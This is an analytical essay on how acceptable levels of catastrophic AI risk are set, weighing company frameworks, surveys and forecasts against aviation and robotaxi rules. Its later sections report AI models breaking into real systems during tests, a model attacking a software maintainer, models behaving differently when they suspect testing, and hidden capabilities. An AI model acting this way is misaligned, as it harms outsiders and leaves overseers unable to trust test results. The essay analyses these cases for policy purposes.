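The example also shows the main weakness of risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues warn that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and in the example nobody could prove that an analyst who guessed ten groups was wrong. They suggest, among other remedies, having different assessors estimate different steps so that no one person can steer the total. They also think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limit. For now, they think risk estimates should inform decisions about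 a model but not determine them.

Other industries offer less help than one might expect. Koessler and colleagues report that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from another industry or country. The yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million, for moving dangerous goods in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for some Swiss installations and tunnels. Differences in caution between the Swiss and the British are unlikely to explain all of this 100,000-fold gap.

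The British government's AI Security Institute and the OECD held a workshop on AI risk thresholds with people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The summary, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, says aviation's precise limits may not suit AI because the models keep changing, there are few past incidents to learn from, and one model has many uses. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it. That is a fair point, although a reactor, unlike an AI model, has one use and stays in one place.

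### Companies choose the level

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. No company stated the risk it would tolerate as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm would be too high.

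Almost every company scored zero on asking outsiders, including the public, how much risk is tolerable. Google DeepMind got 10 percent for referring to research and industry forums, which hardly counts as asking the public. The reviewers scored only what the frameworks promise, so a company could have consulted people without saying so. The reviewers also work for SaferAI, a group that wants stricter risk management and helped write one of the 12 frameworks.

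OpenAI and Anthropic had also reserved the right to take their competitors into account. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic's framework allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous system without similar ones, since Anthropic's own model would then add little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single company, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, regardless of how much risk the public would have accepted.

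The EU has made companies write down their risk thresholds but has not set the level. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that includes risk acceptance criteria, the company's own rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. These criteria must contain measurable tiers based at least on what the model can do, but the company decides how much risk a tier represents. The Commission gained powers in August 2026 to restrict a model or have it withdrawn, so it could in time push companies towards a common level.

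California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each breach, so a company that makes fewer commitments has fewer it can be fined for breaking.

Federal arrangements are harder to describe because officials have disclosed so little. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reported that the administration would not release details. Without them, Americans cannot tell whether they agree with any threshold officials may be applying.

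### What experts think of asking the public

Experts mostly dislike the present arrangement, but few would give the public a large part in changing it. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 specialists from government, business, universities and campaign groups, out of 379 invited in autumn 2024. Respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They firmly rejected letting companies alone set thresholds (−1.43), leaned against leaving it to governments alone (−0.42), and preferred panels of companies, governments, academics and the people affected (1.08).

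Experts who were asked whose views should feed into the thresholds scored academics at 1.43, AI companies at 1.12, the people most affected at 1.04 and the public at 0.66. It is odd that they scored the public below the companies, because one of their strongest points of agreement (1.54) was that conflicts of interest can distort the process. Some explained that ordinary people lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a good reason not to ask the public how likely a disaster is, but they could still be asked how likely a disaster would have to be before they wanted the work stopped, since that is a question of values.

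The experts were neutral (−0.02) on basing thresholds on the risks people run in everyday life, the method Chauncey Starr used in 1969. Their doubts make sense because a person's choice to drive to work reflects the danger she accepts for herself, not the chance she would accept of killing a tenth of humanity.

These averages come from a group in which about 61 percent of those who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain or France. Schuett and colleagues point out that asking people about thresholds may suggest to them that thresholds are desirable. Their separate public consultation drew 45 people, who had to log in to a website to comment, so it is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

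### What Australians say they would accept

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Michael Noetel, 2026) describes the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), which questioned 933 Australians. Ninety-four percent expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and a majority would support a delay of 50 years.

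The question about delay is better than most in this field because respondents must weigh safety against what they would give up for it, but it is still hard to answer well. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, a tenth of humanity. If a ten-year delay cut its probability by 4.5 percentage points, the delay would save 36 million lives on average. But if advanced AI would save four million lives a year through better medicine, the delay would also lose 40 million lives, roughly canceling the benefit. If the catastrophe meant extinction, the delay would save 360 million lives on average, far more than it lost. Two people with the same attitude to risk could therefore answer differently because they pictured different benefits or different disasters.

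Another question asked about accepting a risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1 percent risk, while the other half did not rule it out. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44 percent of the sample expected aviation-grade safety from AI and were also open to a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, which is far more risk than airline passengers accept. They may have had chatbots in mind for one question and something far more powerful for the other, or they may have taken "aviation standards" to mean inspections and crash investigators more than a death rate.

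A poll by the Lowy Institute, a think tank, found that 65 percent of Australians thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, up from 52 percent in 2024, according to Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026).

### Where the 4,000 comes from

Noetel's main claim is that expert forecasts put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times above the aviation standard that Australians expect. Commercial flying kills about 150 people a year, so the claim implies about 600,000 AI deaths a year, which the article compares to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

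The figures match the forecasts of a tournament held in 2022. Its superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a 2.1 percent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, including a 0.38 percent chance of extinction. AI specialists gave 12 percent and 3 percent. Noetel may have used a different method, but the following arithmetic gives almost the same answer:

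1. Multiply the chance of extinction by 8 billion people: 0.38 percent comes to about 30 million expected deaths.
2. Multiply the remaining chance of catastrophe by 800 million people: 1.75 percent comes to 14 million.
3. Divide the total of 44 million by the 75 years to 2100, which gives about 590,000 a year.
4. Divide by aviation's 150, which gives about 3,900.

The specialists' forecasts give about 28,000 by the same steps, close to the 30,000 that Noetel reports for AI experts.

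Most of the gap comes from the least certain number, the chance of extinction. Extinction accounts for two thirds of the superforecasters' expected deaths, although they gave it a chance of less than 1 in 250. The table shows how much the multiple changes with the forecast. Its last two rows use the median expert forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). These rows count only 800 million deaths for any catastrophe, so their multiples are minimums.

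| Forecast | Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Expected deaths a year | Multiple of aviation's deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.1% | 590,000 | 3,900 |
| The same, leaving out extinction | 2.1% | 230,000 | 1,500 |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 12% | 4.2 million | 28,000 |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 2% | 210,000 | 1,400 |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 10% | 1.1 million | 7,100 |

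The comparison itself matters as much as the forecast. Everyone on Earth is exposed to an AI catastrophe, while only passengers are exposed to most of the risk of flying. Spread over 8 billion people, 590,000 deaths a year is a risk of about 1 in 13,500 each. By Noetel's figure of one death in 30 million per flight, somebody who takes ten flights a year runs a risk of 1 in 3 million, so AI would be about 220 times as dangerous for that person. It would be about three times as dangerous as British roads. It would even fall just inside the 1 in 10,000 at which Britain's Health and Safety Executive normally calls an imposed risk unacceptable. (Regulators often set separate and stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once, which this one certainly would.)

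The ratio of 4,000 is therefore one of several defensible figures, and one of the more alarming. But nearly every version puts the risk from AI far above the risk from flying, which supports the direction of Noetel's argument. The argument's weak point is that all the versions depend on the forecasts.

### How much the forecasts can bear

Experts disagree about those forecasts more than public polls on robotaxis have varied. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent because some respondents gave very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these answers with those of an audience at Harvard, whose mean before the event was 50.5 percent. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, so its answer mostly reflects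 the views of people drawn to such events.

Differing definitions add to the confusion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham, Noetel and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took further precautions. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to, for example, democracy. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85 percent or more. Yet the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of an AI event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050 at only 62 percent. The risks surely overlap, and one survey counted harms that the other left out, but the two sets of estimates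 are still hard to reconcile. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking for such probabilities because a single number doesn't show how unsure researchers are. They surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in summer 2024 and asked what one thing worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk, while about 11 percent named malicious use and 9 percent misinformation. These results help correct the idea that the whole field expects doom, but they don't contradict the forecasts. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5 percent chance may reasonably worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

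In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, members of the public gave an AI event a 35 percent chance, while experts gave it 62 percent and superforecasters 70 percent. Correcting the public's mistakes about the size of a risk, as Cass Sunstein recommends, would in this case mean making people more worried.

### Ten quiet years

With robotaxis, experience gradually replaces guesses like these. It can do much less for rare catastrophes. Suppose ten years pass without one. If p is the yearly chance of a catastrophe, the chance of ten quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^10. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives the highest yearly chance that the quiet decade leaves standing at 95 percent confidence:

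p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten years without an AI catastrophe would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only a yearly chance above about 26 percent. Few people in the debate think the chance is that high, so the decade would do little to settle their disagreement. Ruling out a yearly chance above 1 percent would take about 300 years. The superforecasters' estimate of 2 percent by 2100 is about 0.03 percent a year, and showing that the chance is no higher would take about 11,000 years without a catastrophe. RAND used the same arithmetic for road deaths, but a robotaxi company can collect miles faster by putting more cars on the road, and there is no similar way to speed up the collection of years.

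Ten years without a disaster should still change the estimate of someone who starts out undecided. Suppose a minister thinks the yearly chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 5 percent or 0.1 percent. The chance of ten years without one is 60 percent at the higher risk and 99 percent at the lower risk, so after such a decade the minister should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50 percent to 38 percent. This is a meaningful change, but it would not justify dropping safeguards.

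Judging future risk from a safety record assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. A record built up on today's models would provide little evidence about the safety of far more capable models. Stelling and colleagues add that some harms could be irreversible, leaving no chance to learn from a first accident. They also warn that a capable model might hide dangerous abilities from its testers.

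### What smaller failures can teach

AI companies can also learn from smaller failures. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies record near misses, as airlines do, along with small harms and the conditions that make large harms possible.

Suppose a catastrophe would need three things to happen: a model escapes its test environment, staff fail to notice in time, and the model then causes harm on a vast scale. Suppose also that companies report 20 escapes a year, five of which staff notice only days later, and that nobody has data on the last step. If one unnoticed escape in 1,000 would end in catastrophe, the yearly chance is about 0.5 percent. If one in a million would, it is 0.0005 percent. Because the near misses can't narrow this range, a regulator couldn't use them to show that the risk is below any threshold. But if better security cut the escapes from 20 to ten and nothing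 else changed, the risk would halve in either case, so the regulator could still tell that it was falling.

The first two steps happened in 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

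Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Under Slovic's idea of signal value, these events are serious even if they did little damage, because the same kind of failure happened at three companies. As with robotaxi crashes, though, the number of incidents is hard to interpret without the number of tests.

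The most informative case is a July test of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the model took hostile action against a real software project and its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Its staff then replayed the scenario and, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), reported behavior that accident counts could not have revealed. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

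Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so fewer near misses in testing could mean that the model is safer or only that it is better at recognising tests. Robotaxi testing doesn't have this problem, because a robotaxi doesn't recognise an inspector and drive more carefully. This ambiguity is the strongest reason to doubt that AI companies can learn from near misses as airlines do.

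### Who acted in 2026, and why

OpenAI's response looks most like the process that has worked for cars. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (Axios, August 2026) had reported an earlier two-week pause of some training in August. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs with no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which California requires for driverless cars.

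A limit of 35 seconds is as specific as California's rule that robotaxi companies must answer an emergency line within 30 seconds. But the California rule binds every robotaxi company in the state, while OpenAI can change its own limit whenever it likes. No one ordered the pauses, either. The September incident is enough to explain the second one, though it came in a month when public attention to AI risk was rising sharply. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) recounts that an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning about human extinction. Publicity may have made OpenAI more willing to announce a pause that it would have made anyway.

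On 12 June, before any of this, the Commerce Department took the US government's most forceful step by using export controls against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order suspended access by any foreign national, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July. In the institute's survey, which closed two days before the order, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first release of a model on safety grounds by 2030. The order didn't count as such a restriction because the models were already on sale.

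Public alarm is a poor explanation for that order, because the order came seven weeks before Anthropic's first disclosure and three months before the surge of attention in September. It also restricted people by nationality, which suggests that officials were more concerned about foreign rivals than accidents, since an unsafe model is just as dangerous when an American uses it. Anthropic had already held back its earlier Mythos model, based on its own judgment of the danger, before officials acted.

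After the break-ins became public, no regulator appears to have restricted the models involved. The closest thing to an official response was the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection investigation, which reportedly sought documents about safety incidents. California took Waymo off the freeways within a week of incidents that injured nobody, because the state had issued a permit that it could restrict. Frontier models have no such permit, and this difference in legal powers explains the contrast better than any difference in public concern.

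Public alarm would be most likely to show in Congress. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals that members had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, as the FDA does for the riskiest medical devices. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

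None of these bills is law, although most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. That concern and the summer's disclosures may well have contributed to the bills, but we can't separate their effects based on timing. If one of the bills passed, the regulator would have to decide what "dangerous" means. In making that decision, US officials could for the first time ask the public how much catastrophic risk it accepts and then hold companies to the answer.

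### Risks that cross borders

California and Texas can have different rules for robotaxis because a crash in one state doesn't endanger people in the other, but countries can't divide up catastrophic AI risk this way. Koessler and colleagues note that a threshold for frontier AI may need to count harm anywhere in the world, since companies sell their models globally and a cyberattack can reach any connected system. If a cautious country bars a model, its people lose the benefits but still face much of the risk.

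Four in five Australian respondents would wait ten years for a safer version of advanced AI, but the leading developers are American and Chinese, so no Australian law could impose the delay. Australia can still adopt narrower measures. Noetel wants compulsory safety tests, independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and reports that nine in ten Australians say such measures would increase their trust. The government has announced an AI safety institute. However, its Productivity Commission has argued that AI-specific rules should be a "last resort", while 74 percent of the survey's respondents feared that the government would regulate too little.

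For 19 days in June, Australians lost access to two of the world's most capable models. Officials in Washington made the decision and had no reason to ask what risk Australians would accept.
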